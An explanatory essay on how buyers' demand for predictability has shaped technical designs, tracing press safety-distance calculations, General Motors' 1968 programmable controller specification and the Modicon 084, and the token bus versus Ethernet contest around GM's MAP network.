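# How buyer demand for predictability has steered past technology architectures

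## What predictability means and how buyers can demand it

Many companies and governments that buy technical systems want predictability as well as speed and capability. Predictability is how well a buyer can foresee, before using a system, what it will do and how badly it can fail. Since the 1960s, buyers of factory controllers, aircraft electronics, databases, secure computers and credit models have asked for it. In some of these markets, their demand helped decide which technical design won. In others, they bought something cheaper or faster instead.

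Suppose a factory is choosing between two controllers for a metal press. A controller is a small industrial computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, runs its program and switches the outputs. Each repetition is called a cycle. One controller always finishes a cycle within 20 milliseconds. The other averages 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 500.

The press has a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks one of them. The curtain has to stand far enough from the moving parts that the press comes to rest before the hand arrives. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator, gives the formula in the industry's own press standard:

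Ds = K × (Ts + Tc + Tr + Tbm) + Dpf

Ds is the minimum distance and K is the speed of a hand, 63 inches per second. The brackets contain the time the press takes to stop (Ts), the response times of the control system (Tc) and the curtain (Tr), and an allowance for variation in the brake (Tbm). Dpf adds a small distance for how far a finger can get through the beams before the curtain detects it.

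If the response time is one cycle, the steady controller adds 63 × 0.020, or 1.26 inches. The quick controller's worst cycle adds 31.5 inches. Its average cycle of 5 milliseconds would add only a third of an inch, but that figure isn't safe to use, because a hand may cross the curtain during the slow cycle. The steady controller's distance can double, since a hand that breaks the beam just after the controller has read its sensors isn't detected until the next cycle. The quick controller's can also double if two slow cycles come in a row. The operator of the quick press therefore has to work two and a half feet further back all day because of a slow cycle that might happen once a week, and a factory may well pay extra to avoid that.

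Controller makers build for customers who reason this way. ABB's *Watchdog handling in IEC tasks* gives the default settings for one of its product lines, in which a task runs every 10 milliseconds and a watchdog timer raises an error if the task takes longer than 20. The quick controller's bad cycle would trigger that error. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a controller manual, gives a default limit of 150 milliseconds. If a cycle exceeds that limit, the controller runs an error routine. It stops if the programmer has not supplied a routine or if the cycle runs another 150 milliseconds. Siemens also suggests raising the minimum cycle time to make cycles vary less, which deliberately slows the controller.

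Averages mislead outside factories as well. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes servers that typically answer in 10 milliseconds but take a second for one request in a hundred. If a web service needs only one such server to respond to a user, one user in a hundred has to wait. If it needs answers from 100 of them, the, chance that at least one is slow and delays the response is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

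### Properties that are easy to confuse

Predictability is always relative to assumptions. *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* (Stankovic and Ramamritham, 1990) defines it as being able to show that a system meets its requirements, given what its designers assumed about failures and workload. In the paper's example, engineers can work out an assembly line's timing in advance for up to five items a minute, but the line fails at six. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability more broadly, as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. Neither definition implies that the system is good, since a buyer can also foresee bad outcomes.

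*Determinism* is narrower. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same inputs in the same state, and engineers who work on networks and control usually add "within a known time". Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models of a system, and that it depends on what the modeller counts as inputs and behaviour. The quick controller may be deterministic if behaviour means only which outputs it switches, but if behaviour also includes when it switches them, it is not deterministic unless the model's inputs cover everything that can interrupt the program.

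A program can also be deterministic and consistently wrong. Payroll software that applies last year's tax rate will make the same mistake on every payslip. *Reliability* is how often a system does what it should over repeated use, and what it should do can differ from its written specification. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) counts it as a failure when a system follows its specification exactly but the specification did not adequately describe the job. Conversely, a program can be reliable without being deterministic. A sorting program that makes random choices takes a different path each time but still puts the list in the right order.

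*Bounded delay* means a guaranteed maximum time for a message or computation, rather than a good average. The buyer has to check what the guarantee covers. Stankovic and Ramamritham describe a system that always begins to handle an interruption within 30 microseconds (millionths of a second). Vendors could truthfully call it predictable, but new interruptions can delay work already under way, so no task is guaranteed to finish on time.

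An average success rate, like an average delay, hides variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and choose their own actions, usually with software tools. The researchers run each task many times and score the agent's consistency on it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. For example, a regular agent might succeed on the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, while an erratic agent has an 80 percent chance on each of the 100. Both average 80 percent, but the regular agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. A customer can learn which 20 tasks the regular agent fails and give those to people, but has to check everything the erratic agent does. The paper uses the word "predictability" more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated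 confidence matches its results. It measures the severity of failures separately, because an average can hide a small risk of catastrophe.

*Auditability* is whether an outsider can reconstruct afterwards what a system did and why. The quick controller could keep a complete log and be fully auditable, which would help the accident investigator more than the operator. A sealed device with no log might behave identically every time but leave an investigator nothing to examine. The properties still support one another to a degree. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent is harder to audit when it takes a different route to its answer on each run.

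*Controllability* is whether the people responsible for a system can limit, correct or stop what it does. A learner driver is unpredictable, but an instructor with a second brake pedal keeps the car controllable. A press with the steady controller and no stop button is predictable but not controllable. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, says that control has to pass from the system to a person or another outside agent, which takes time and effort and involves some uncertainty during the handover. A stop button that works only after the damage is done provides very little control.

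Finally, there is *assurance*, the evidence from testing, review or proof that a system has the properties its seller claims. A system may have a property without anyone being able to show it. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, an international standard for placing safeguards such as light curtains, requires engineers who measure a machine's stopping time to use the highest of ten readings, according to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics. That is better than using the average, but if one controller cycle in a thousand is slow, ten readings have only about a 1 percent chance of catching a slow one. A buyer who cares about rare events therefore needs evidence about the controller's internal design.

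### Architecture, and why it is hard to change

An architecture is the basic technical design of a system, and it is hard to change once people have built products on it. One architectural choice for AI agents is whether a language model decides every step or ordinary program code fixes some steps and leaves the rest to the model. The second design is called a scripted agent.

Predictability often has to come from the architecture because the features that make computers fast on average also make their timing irregular. A cache, for example, keeps recently used data close to the processor, so a program runs quickly when the data it needs is there and waits when it isn't. Gardner (1999) notes that designers who need firm deadlines either switch such features off or plan for the worst case, and that both choices lower average performance. Stankovic and Ramamritham describe a system with 100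 repeating tasks whose designers removed caches and virtual memory (which moves data between memory and disk) and fixed a schedule for every task. This guaranteed every deadline, provided the worst-case times were accurate and nothing broke down, but the system was completely inflexible, and only 25 of the 100 tasks were critical. Stankovic and Ramamritham think designers overdo this, and buyers who demand guarantees for everything encourage the same mistake.

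Adding predictability later is difficult. In *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases*, Stankovic, Son and Hansson (1999) argue that a few improvements cannot make an ordinary database meet deadlines. Timing depends on the lowest-level mechanisms for reaching the data, so the overall architecture has to change. Faster hardware does not remove the problem, since a transaction can still wait behind another one that has locked the same record. By then, customers have also written their own programs for the old design and trained staff on it. A buyer who asks for predictability before the design settles can get it for a modest price, whereas adding it later would mean replacing most of the system.

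As a partial way around this, Stankovic and Ramamritham propose leaving a complex activity unpredictable and guaranteeing only a simple fallback that puts the system in a safe state. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds away and the fallback needs at most 10, the complex program can run for 90 milliseconds, and the fallback takes over if it hasn't finished. Dean and Barroso's *The Tail at Scale* describes a related technique. In one Google benchmark, engineers sent a second copy of a request to another server whenever the first had not answered within 10 milliseconds. This cut the 99.9th-percentile read time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and added 2 percent more requests. Individual servers were as irregular as before, but the customer saw a fairly regular service. Google's version improves the odds of a fast response without guaranteeing one, and Stankovic and Ramamritham still want full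 guarantees for critical tasks, where the work itself must finish on time and a safe stop is not enough.

### How a demand reaches the designer

The most direct way for buyers to demand predictability is to write a specification that states what the system must do, preferably with numbers. Suppliers then compete to build it, as they did when General Motors wanted a replacement for the relay panels in its car plants. Engineers remain free to choose the design if the buyer requires a response within 20 milliseconds, but a rule such as "use no caches" fixes part of the architecture. This method suits buyers large enough that suppliers will build something new for them.

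A buyer can also join a standards committee. ISO and IEC develop standards in technical committees where national standards bodies take part, and a company usually joins through its national body. The resulting standard can bind suppliers the company has never dealt with. But suppliers also send engineers, and often have more at stake in the wording, so the buyer will probably have to compromise.

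Large organisations sometimes issue a purchasing mandate, a rule that every product of a certain kind they buy must have a given feature. The US Defense Department issued one for the Ada programming language. A mandate combines many separate purchases into one demand, and its success depends largely on how firmly the officials in charge resist requests for exemptions.

A buyer can also accept only products that an outside examiner has certified. The buyer is then paying for assurance as much as for the property itself. Because examination takes time and covers only a particular version, certification tends to favour designs that are simple to examine and to make suppliers reluctant to change them afterwards.

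The last route, refusing to buy, is open to even the smallest customer, but it is also the vaguest. A designer who loses a sale may not learn whether the customer wanted shorter worst-case delays, a lower price or a different appearance. Even many lost sales do not give the designer a specification if the customers refused for different reasons.

### Demand and regulation

Buyers demand predictability when they expect to benefit from it, and they can drop the requirement when the price is too high. A public authority can also require predictability through regulation, which applies whether or not buyers would have chosen it. In practice, demand and regulation are hard to distinguish.

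The US federal rule that OSHA reproduces calculates the safety distance for a press by multiplying hand speed by the press's stopping time, leaving out the controller's response time. The industry standard includes it. A factory owner who asks for a fast, steady controller may therefore be obeying the law, following a voluntary standard that goes beyond the law, or trying not to injure anyone, and the purchase order would look the same in each case.

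Voluntary standards also take on legal roles. According to the cover notice on the 2022 voting draft of ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems*, reviewers were to judge the draft for commercial and user purposes, and national regulations might one day refer to it. The European Union has a formal procedure for this. A manufacturer who follows the European version of ISO 13855 (for an earlier edition, see ISO, 2010) is legally presumed to meet EU requirements only if the EU has cited that version in its Official Journal. Customers and regulators can also use the same text from the start. iTeh Standards' *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a seller's description of the ISO/IEC specification, lists regulators, procurement officers and auditors among the specification's users.

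Governments buy technology as well as regulate it, and regulated companies pass their obligations on to their suppliers. A bank that has to justify its lending to a regulator will ask its software vendor for a model it can explain. The vendor sees this as customer demand, but the bank might never have asked without pressure from its regulator. The best evidence of demand independent of regulation comes from buyers who asked for predictability before a rule existed, or who paid for more than the rule required.

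### Three questions for each case

Whether buyers steered a technology comes down to three questions, and they apply equally to factory controllers and to credit models.

1. What did buyers ask for?
2. What did they buy?
3. Would the same design have won without them?

Specifications, committee records and surveys record stated demand, which is what buyers asked for. Buyers give up nothing by asking, and hardly anyone answering a survey says they want less reliability. Purchases are better evidence because they show what buyers will pay for, known as revealed demand. But a product has many properties, and a purchase doesn't show which of them the buyer wanted. A company that buys a steady controller may have wanted the steadiness or the local repair service. Sales under a mandate show what the mandate's author wanted, and sales in a market with one supplier show very little.

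The hardest question to settle is whether the design would have won anyway, because we can't observe the same market without the demand for predictability. The predictable design may also have been cheaper, or the dominant supplier may already have been making it, in which case buyers would have got predictability without asking for it. The useful comparisons are with cases where that demand was missing: another industry that faced the same technical choice, a period before buyers organised or after they stopped insisting, or a rival product that offered more speed and fewer guarantees at a lower price.

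## Factory controllers: General Motors and the programmable logic controller

In the late 1960s the Hydra-matic division of General Motors made about two million automatic transmissions a year in Ypsilanti, Michigan, on long automatic lines. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) describes one line that turned raw castings into finished transmission cases. It was 420 feet long, with 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools.

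Relays controlled these lines. A relay is a switch that opens or closes when current flows through a coil. Electricians could build rules such as "run the drill only if the part is clamped and the guard is closed" by wiring the contacts of some relays to the coils of others. Each machine usually had its own cabinet of relays and timers. Heat, arcing and electrical noise made the parts fail often. Ball gives an estimate of $1,600 a minute, in 1965 dollars, for downtime on one line.

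The panels were also hard to change, because engineers had to redraw the diagrams and then rewire the cabinet, and they often skipped the redrawing. *Digital Computer-Industrial Controller System and Apparatus* (Fletcher and Rosseau, 1972), a patent for a replacement for the panels, attributes erratic behaviour and major breakdowns to undocumented repairs. A panel with an out-of-date diagram might do the same thing every day, but nobody could be sure what it would do after the next change.

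Computers were an obvious alternative, and Hydra-matic already ran three successfully for testing and assembly. But most minicomputer installations still cost about $200,000, according to *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*, an earlier Control Engineering article by Ball. Plant managers also wanted little to do with computers. Some purchasing departments made it difficult to buy anything called a computer. For that reason, one manufacturer sold its small computer as a "Programmed Digital Controller," according to the Computer History Museum's *PDC-808, serial #1*.

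### The 1968 specification

In April 1968 Dave Emmett, who ran Hydra-matic's circuit group, proposed a "standard machine controller" to replace the relays. His colleague Bill Stone presented the idea at a machine-tool conference in May, and the division sent a request to suppliers in June. The technical requirements filled only four pages, according to Control Engineering Россия's *Борьба за разработку ПЛК* (2014), a Russian magazine article based on conversations with Emmett. Ball's two articles give the main items:

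- **Construction:** modular, with solid-state electronics in place of relays.
- **Environment:** able to work on a factory floor near high voltages and vibration.
- **Inputs:** 32, expandable to 256, accepting 120-volt AC signals through built-in isolation.
- **Outputs:** 16, expandable to 128, with at least sixteen that could supply 4 amps at 120 volts AC.
- **Indicators:** a display of the state of input and output signals.
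- **Timers:** eight running at once, adjustable from 0.1 to 10 seconds.
- **Memory:** at least 1K (1,024 words), expandable to 4K. The Russian article adds that each word had to have at least eight bits.
- **Power failure:** no loss of the program in an outage of up to 12 hours.
- **Programming:** easy to program and reprogram.

These requirements left the internal architecture open, and a supplier could test its design against most of them. The requirement for easy programming was the vaguest, and it mattered most in the end. The list set no maximum response time.

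### Three prototypes and one set of figures

Seven companies received the request and three built prototypes: Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading minicomputer maker; Information Instruments (3-I), a small contractor that already worked for Hydra-matic; and Bedford Associates, a Massachusetts engineering consultancy that set up a new company, Modicon, to make its controller. Two of the designs required programs in Boolean equations, logical formulas such as "motor = run AND clamped". The third used ladder diagrams, the drawings electricians already used to wire relay panels.

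| | DEC PDP-14 | 3-I PDQ-II | Modicon 084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered in 1969 | June | Late summer | November |
| Machine | Gear grinder | Part of an assembly machine | Gear grinder |
| Program | Boolean equations | Boolean equations | Ladder diagram |
| To change it | Punch a new tape and send to DEC for a new memory board, which took about a week | Punch a new tape with the help of a minicomputer and use a special loader | Key in the change on a plug-in panel |
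| Time in service | Until 1971 | Until 1971 | More than ten years |

Stone reported results at the same conference in May 1970. Relay controls had averaged 26 failures a month for every 100 machine inputs, and Stone projected 8 with the new controller. Electrical maintenance fell from about 26 hours a month per 100 inputs to 13.

These figures are rough. The 8 was a projection from early use, and the relay maintenance hours came from transfer lines, whereas the new controller was running a gear grinder. If all the maintenance time went on failures, the average failure took an hour with relays and about 1.6 hours with the new controller, so failures became rarer but perhaps slower to fix. The economic case hardly depended on precise figures, though, because early controllers cost between $3,500 and $7,000 and, at $1,600 a minute, one paid for itself by preventing less than five minutes of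 downtime.

Stone took almost all of the results from the PDP-14, because it had been running for nearly a year. These results help explain why General Motors gave up relays, but not why it chose the 084. Hydra-matic removed the PDP-14 the following year, even though it had produced the good results.

### Why the electricians preferred the 084

Ball puts ladder diagrams first among the reasons. Boolean equations suited computer engineers, but plant engineers and electricians already understood ladder diagrams. With the 084, they could read and change the program beside the machine.

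Fletcher and Rosseau's patent, which Modicon owned, describes how the controller was programmed. The user plugged in a portable panel, dialled the number of a line in the diagram, chose a type of contact, dialled the relay that controlled it and pressed a button to enter it. The panel could also show what was already programmed at any position. A central computer, connected by telephone line, could print the whole program as a ladder diagram, which gave the plant an accurate record of what the controller was doing. Dick Morley, who led the design at Bedford, said the controller had cut programming on one machine-tool project from six months to six days. That is the maker's own figure, but even a much smaller saving would have mattered to a plant that changed its machines often.

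Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had a good reason for its less convenient design. Its sales brochure *The PDP-14 Programmable Controller* (1972) explains that the program was stored in a braid of wires so that electrical interference could not alter it. This made the PDP-14 more predictable in one respect, since neither a voltage spike nor a hurried electrician could change its program, but it also made the controller harder to correct. A cautious buyer might want either protection against accidental changes or ease of correction, and Hydra-matic's staff preferred a program they could fix themselves.

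It is less clear how formally they rejected DEC's design. According to Ball, Hydra-matic's management said that all three prototypes met the specification. But Control Engineering Россия quotes a Hydra-matic comparison in which the PDP-14 failed on data storage because its memory was read-only. The evaluators also marked DEC down for being the only supplier that would not provide a program listing for the wiring table. They expected such a listing to speed up installation and reduce mistakes. Both accounts may be right, because the division did not settle its final requirements until June 1970, and the PDP-14 could have met the original request but failed the later one.

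Hydra-matic was also divided. Its computer group preferred the PDQ-II, which was fast and could handle complicated equations. Emmett's circuit group campaigned for the 084 because the group expected lower training and support costs, and Emmett thought a new technology would spread only if it copied existing practice. One engineer who worked on the requirements remembered the rivalry as a fight over territory. Elsewhere in General Motors, people with different skills made different choices. In *Memories from John Beattie*, Beattie recalls joining the company's Inland division in 1972 with an interest in minicomputers and proposing a PDP-14, linked to a DEC computer, for four lines that made foam seat pads.

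Ruggedness also mattered, although the evidence for this is partisan. Emmett considered the 084 the only one of the three with proper protection against factory conditions, while DEC advertised a standard industrial enclosure that needed no cooling. In Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Christening the controller*, Morley says an engineer at the machine builder Landis wrapped live welding cables around an 084, poured a Coke over it and challenged DEC's president to do the same with his machine. Morley also says DEC soon cancelled the PDP-14, but DEC was still advertising it in 1972.

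By then DEC had changed the PDP-14. Digital Equipment Corporation's *Control Relay Translator* (1972) announces free software for programming it from ladder diagrams, though the engineer still needed a separate DEC computer to enter the diagram. DEC had also added an optional memory that users could rewrite. Other manufacturers adopted ladder diagrams as well. DEC's changes are better evidence of demand than the wording of the 1968 request, because DEC had already built a different design and spent money to make it more like the one customers were buying.

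### How a ladder program runs

A ladder diagram has two vertical power lines with horizontal rungs between them. Each rung has contacts on the left and a coil on the right. If there is a path of closed contacts from left to right, the coil switches on. A slash marks a contact that is closed when its signal is off. A simple program for a grinder might have three rungs:

```
1  |--+--[ Start ]--+--[ Guard closed ]------( Run )---|
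      |             |
      +--[ Run ]----+

2  |--[ Run ]--[ Part clamped ]--------------( Motor )-|

3  |--[ Run ]--[/ Motor ]--------------------( Lamp )--|
```

Suppose the guard is closed and the part is clamped. When the operator presses Start, rung 1 switches Run on, and the Run contact on the rung's lower branch keeps Run on after the operator lets go. Rung 2 then starts the motor. Rung 3 lights a warning lamp if Run is on but the motor is off, which here means the part is not clamped. Opening the guard breaks rung 1, which turns off Run and therefore the motor.

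Engineers call each cycle of the controller a scan. A modern controller copies all the inputs into memory, solves the rungs from top to bottom, and only then writes the results to the outputs. Digital Equipment Corporation's *PDP 14 Product Summary* (1972), for example, gives a scan time of about 15 milliseconds for each 1K of memory.

As with the light curtain, a change that just misses one reading of the inputs is not detected until the next. The longest response to an open guard is therefore two scans, or 2 × 15 = 30 milliseconds, plus any delay in the input circuit and the motor's own switchgear. If rung 2 came above rung 1, the motor rung would use the old value of Run for one more scan, and the longest response would be 45 milliseconds plus the same delays. An engineer can calculate either figure before connecting the machine.

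The first controllers used simpler versions of this cycle. The PDP-14 tested each input when it reached the relevant rung, so a change normally waited no more than about one scan, which took about 60 milliseconds for a full 4K program. Morley's memoir, *The History of the PLC*, gives a relay's response time as about a sixtieth of a second, or 17 milliseconds. A controller could therefore be slower than a single relay and still be fast enough for the machine. Modicon accepted the slower speed deliberately, since Fletcher and Rosseau list giving up computer time for easier programming among the aims of their invention.

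A minicomputer of the period typically relied on interrupts. When a signal arrived, the computer paused its current task, ran a short routine for that signal and then resumed the task. If the routine for the guard took 2 milliseconds and nothing else was happening, the motor would stop after 2 milliseconds, far sooner than with the ladder program. If 20 other signals arrived first and each needed 2 milliseconds, the motor would stop after 42 milliseconds. Schweber (2016) concludes in *How the PLC Revolutionized Industrial Process Control* that such a computer had no guaranteed maximum cycle time. That is slightly too strong, because an engineer can calculate a limit if the number and frequency of interrupts are known. But the calculation has to cover every signal in the system, whereas the ladder program checks the guard once per scan however busy the rest of the machine is.

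The scan guarantees this only if the program is short enough. Morley recalls that Modicon later added a block to its ladder language for complex functions such as motor control, expecting customers to use it occasionally. The first customer put one on every line, so the scan ran far beyond its permitted time and the controller's "run" light went out.

### Did General Motors ask for determinism?

Other accounts cast doubt on Schweber's claim that the General Motors request required both ladder programming and deterministic timing. If the claim is correct, a large buyer specified the main features of the programmable controller and the industry supplied them.

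Neither the regular scan nor the ladder-diagram language appears in the requirements that Ball lists. Ball says that Bedford chose ladder diagrams after showing its prototype to machine builders, starting with Landis in April 1968, two months before General Motors sent out its request. *The father of invention* (Dunn, 2009), which is based on an interview with Morley, reports that he had already ruled out interrupts in a memo written on 1 January 1968, and that ladder logic came a few months later. On this evidence, the regular scan was an engineer's idea, and the programming language came from customers other than General Motors.

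The accounts also disagree about how Bedford and General Motors met. Dunn says that Morley's team did not know about Stone's conference paper. Ball writes that Bedford's sales manager was in the audience, muttering that the company already had such a machine. PLCdev, a website for controller programmers, says that Bedford had won a contract and was selling the 084 by June 1969, five months before Ball says Hydra-matic received one. All of these histories appeared decades after the events and depend heavily on memory. Stone's 1968 paper and the four-page request would be better evidence of what the buyer asked for. Modicon's patent application, filed in December 1969, shows that the 084 used ladder diagrams and a repeating scan by then, but not who had asked for them.

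Deterministic timing could not have decided the contest between the PDP-14 and the 084, because both worked through their programs rung by rung. It may have helped both of them against minicomputers, but the price of minicomputers and the six months of programming they required were also strong objections.

Programmable controllers would probably have appeared without General Motors. Bedford had a working prototype before Stone's talk, and the relay maker Struthers-Dunn had begun work on a similar machine in 1967. Transistors and integrated circuits were becoming cheap and reliable enough for several companies to have the same idea. Buyers had more influence over the form the controller took. Machine builders led Modicon to adopt ladder diagrams, and the electricians at Hydra-matic then showed that a large plant would choose a controller because it used them.

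General Motors, which later tried to set a network standard for its factories, also supplied money at a critical time by buying $1 million worth of Modicon controllers, according to Dunn. At early prices, that would have been roughly 140 to 290 units. Even so, Morley calls the first four years of sales "abysmal". The 084 was slow and could do little more than replace relays. Its successor, the 184 of 1973, kept the ladder diagrams, added functions that customers wanted, and became Modicon's real commercial success. Annual industry sales passed $1 billion in little more than a decade.

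### Programmable controllers in 2025 and 2026

The programmable controller remains the usual way to run factory machinery. Schneider Electric, which now owns the Modicon brand, traces its M580 controller back to the 084. Ladder logic is still widely used, alongside text languages and other kinds of diagram.

Manufacturers also sell controllers as software that runs on an industrial PC or a server, so a factory can run several on one computer and update them centrally. But the scan then has to share the computer with other programs, which brings back the minicomputer's problem. Unless the supplier reserves processor time for the control program, the program's worst-case delay depends on what else the computer is running.

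Engineers can now ask a language model to draft control code. A watchdog timer will catch code that takes too long to run, but not faulty logic. If the model left the guard contact out of rung 1, the controller would finish every scan on time and keep the motor running with the guard open. An electrician who can read the ladder might notice the missing contact before anyone starts the machine.

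## Factory networks: General Motors, token bus and Ethernet

Programmable controllers replaced the relays in individual machines. By the end of the 1970s their makers also sold networks for linking controllers, but each maker had its own, such as Modicon's Modbus and Allen-Bradley's Data Highway. Connecting different makes required expensive gateways and protocol converters (Thomesse, 2005, *Fieldbus Technology in Industrial Automation*). General Motors bought factory equipment from more than 100 suppliers and wanted all of it to share one network.

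In the early 1980s General Motors used its buying power to promote token bus, a network whose maximum delay an engineer could calculate. Ethernet had no such maximum, but it still won out over token bus, and it gained guarantees on delay only later.

### How early Ethernet shares a cable

Xerox developed Ethernet in the 1970s to connect office computers and printers. Every station, meaning a computer or other device, was attached to the same cable, and only one could send at a time. A station with a message followed four steps:

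1. Listen until the cable is quiet.
2. Start sending, and keep listening.
3. If another station started at almost the same moment, the two signals collide. Both stations stop.
4. Wait for a random time, then try again.

Engineers call this method CSMA/CD, for "carrier sense multiple access with collision detection". On the 10-megabit version, stations measure the random wait in slots of 51.2 microseconds. After a first collision, each station waits either zero slots or one, so two stations have an even chance of colliding again. After a second collision they choose from four waiting times, and after a third from eight. The chance that the two stations collide three more times in a row is ½ × ¼ × ⅛, or 1 in 64. They normally stop colliding within a millisecond.

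On a busy cable, repeated collisions keep doubling the range of waiting times until it reaches 1,024 slots. A station discards its message after 16 failed attempts, by which time the random waits alone can total as much as 0.37 seconds. The station also has to wait whenever another station is sending, and that time has no limit because nothing reserves a turn for it. An engineer can therefore estimate the odds of a long delay but can't calculate a maximum.

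### How a token bus guarantees a turn

Stations on a token bus also share a cable, but they pass a short message called a token from one to the next in a fixed order. Only the station holding the token may send, and it must pass the token on when its time runs out.

Suppose there are 30 stations and each may hold the token for 2 milliseconds. The unluckiest message arrives just after its station has passed the token on, and waits while all 29 others take their full turns. If passing the token takes 0.1 milliseconds, the longest wait is

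(29 × 2) + (30 × 0.1) = 61 milliseconds.

Even when no other station has anything to send, a token bus station must wait for the token to come round, which takes up to 3 milliseconds. An Ethernet station can send at once in that case. The choice resembles the one between the two press controllers, because Ethernet usually had a shorter average delay but token bus had a shorter worst-case delay.

The 61-millisecond figure also depends on some assumptions. *Effect of the Token Holding Time on MAP Performance* points out that a station whose time expires in the middle of a message may finish sending it. If the longest message takes 1 millisecond, each turn can last 3 milliseconds and the longest wait rises to 90. A station with more messages than fit into one turn must wait for another round to send the rest. If the station holding the token loses power, no station can send until the others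 detect the loss and create a new token.

### The IEEE committee splits the standard

In 1980 Committee 802 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set out to write a single standard for local networks. *IEEE Committee 802 and DIX*, a chapter of the online History of Computer Communications, which is based largely on interviews, describes the fight that followed. In May, DEC, Intel and Xerox offered Ethernet to the committee and made clear that they would build it whatever the members decided.

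Process-control engineers, many of whom had been working on a separate industrial standard called PROWAY, liked the idea of a shared cable but objected to delays that depended on chance. In September Mike Kryskow of Gould-Modicon, which made the Modicon controllers, presented a token bus design. After hearing it, many members doubted that Ethernet could be the standard.

The committee voted in Phoenix in December. IBM's representatives favoured token ring, in which the token travels round a loop of cable, and sided with the process-control engineers against Ethernet. The token camp still fell short of the three-quarters majority it needed, and Ethernet's supporters could not have reached it either. The committee agreed to write two standards, a decision its chairman, Maris Graube, called "sort of a cop out". Robert Rosenthal, who was trying to set network standards for the US government,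 was furious because he now had to choose between them.

The token camp then split as well, and by 1982 the committee was working on three standards: Ethernet, token bus and token ring. *IEEE Committee 802*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that 22 members argued publicly that year that standards would make network chips cheap by narrowing the alternatives, so that each chip could be made in volume. Developing three standards worked against that aim. Ethernet was also well ahead by then, with 24 companies planning products and several chip makers preparing parts.

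The process-control engineers had kept a network with bounded delay under consideration, but suppliers did much to define it. Kryskow agreed to join a start-up, Concord Data Systems, whose founders planned from the beginning to get token bus through the standards committee. Concord's head, Ken Miller, later said, "We pretty much wrote the standard." Concord had customers in mind, but it also had a commercial interest in the standard because it had a product to sell.

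### General Motors chooses token bus

General Motors began its Manufacturing Automation Protocol, or MAP, in 1980 and published a first version in 1982. MAP followed a seven-layer model of communication in which the bottom layers carry signals and control access to the cable, the middle layers find routes and correct errors, and the top layer handles jobs such as transferring files. By mid-1983 the company had chosen token bus for the bottom two layers.

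According to Thomesse, MAP was mainly meant to let machines from different makers communicate without special hardware or software. But bounded delay probably influenced the choice of cable. Boeing ran a sister project for offices, the Technical and Office Protocol (TOP), which used much the same upper layers but ran on Ethernet. Token bus also had a standard for broadband, which divides a cable into channels as cable television does, so a plant could run several networks over one cable.

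General Motors pressed its suppliers hard to adopt MAP. History of Computer Communications' *Ungermann-Bass* quotes Charlie Bass, a founder of the network company Ungermann-Bass, as saying that the head of General Motors called the president of IBM and said, "You're going to do MAP, or we're tossing you out." Bass heard the story from a manager at IBM, so the wording may have been embellished. IBM did take part, as did DEC, one of Ethernet's sponsors.

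The company also looked for allies among other buyers. In March 1984 it held the first meeting of a MAP users group with the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, and 36 companies came. In July it used a token bus to link equipment from seven suppliers in a demonstration at a computer conference in Las Vegas, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Emergence of Technological Order*. Boeing showed eight suppliers exchanging files over Ethernet at the same event.

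Concord had provided the token bus hardware for the General Motors demonstration. According to History of Computer Communications' *Concord Data Systems*, its engineers had put aside a terminal server, the product its customers were asking for, to get ready in time. The gamble seemed to have worked when investors put in $7 million, but General Motors then wanted 10 megabits a second and Concord's equipment ran at 5. In spring 1985 the contract went to Industrial Networking Inc. (INI), a joint venture of Ungermann-Bass and General Electric.

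A larger demonstration followed in November 1985 at Autofact, a trade show in Detroit. Twenty-one companies connected computers, robots and vision systems across five linked networks, one of them in London. Visitors could play the Towers of Hanoi puzzle over the connection. History of Computer Communications' *Autofact Trade Show* also quotes a press report from the time that there were "plenty of demonstrations but few available products".

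### Why MAP failed

General Motors bought what it had asked for. It planned its first plant-wide installations for 1986, at five truck and bus plants and a showcase factory in Saginaw, and it was still adding plants in 1988. Few other manufacturers followed. History of Computer Communications' *Enterprise Network Event (OSI)* reports that fifty suppliers took part in another large event, in Baltimore in June 1988, but that visitors again saw mostly prototypes and experts there said MAP installations were rare.

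Sales were just as discouraging. INI planned to sell $20 million of equipment in 1985. One of its directors remembered sales of about $8 million, and by the end of the year the company had spent $25 million on organisation and development. Ralph Ungermann later said that INI had 70 percent of its market. If that was true in 1985, the whole MAP market was worth about $11 million, or roughly 1 percent of the nearly $1 billion in sales of local networks of all kinds that year. Although General Motors bought an enormous amount of factory equipment, it accounted for only a small part of the demand for networks.

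Low sales volume kept MAP adapters expensive. Connecting a personal computer to MAP cost $3,000 to $4,000 in late 1987, according to Pinto (1987) in *Industrial Computers & Communications*, while a card for a simpler factory network cost $500. For a plant with 200 computers, MAP would have cost $500,000 to $700,000 more. Pinto was an instrument maker who enjoyed mocking MAP, and the $500 card ran at only 1 megabit a second and did far less. Still, a plant manager who needed to link a few machines could reasonably have bought it.

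Ethernet, meanwhile, held the office market. Sales of local networks rose 141 percent in 1983, largely because companies were connecting personal computers, and several chip makers competed to supply Ethernet parts. This is evidence of high volume more than of low prices, but the committee members who wanted cheap chips had expected volume to bring prices down.

Better chips might have lowered the price of MAP. Concord hired a chip maker, AMI, to reduce dozens of token bus components to one or two. The project failed and cost Concord $12 million, which badly damaged the company. But that failure can't explain what happened to MAP as a whole, because INI developed its own chip, won the General Motors contract and still lost money.

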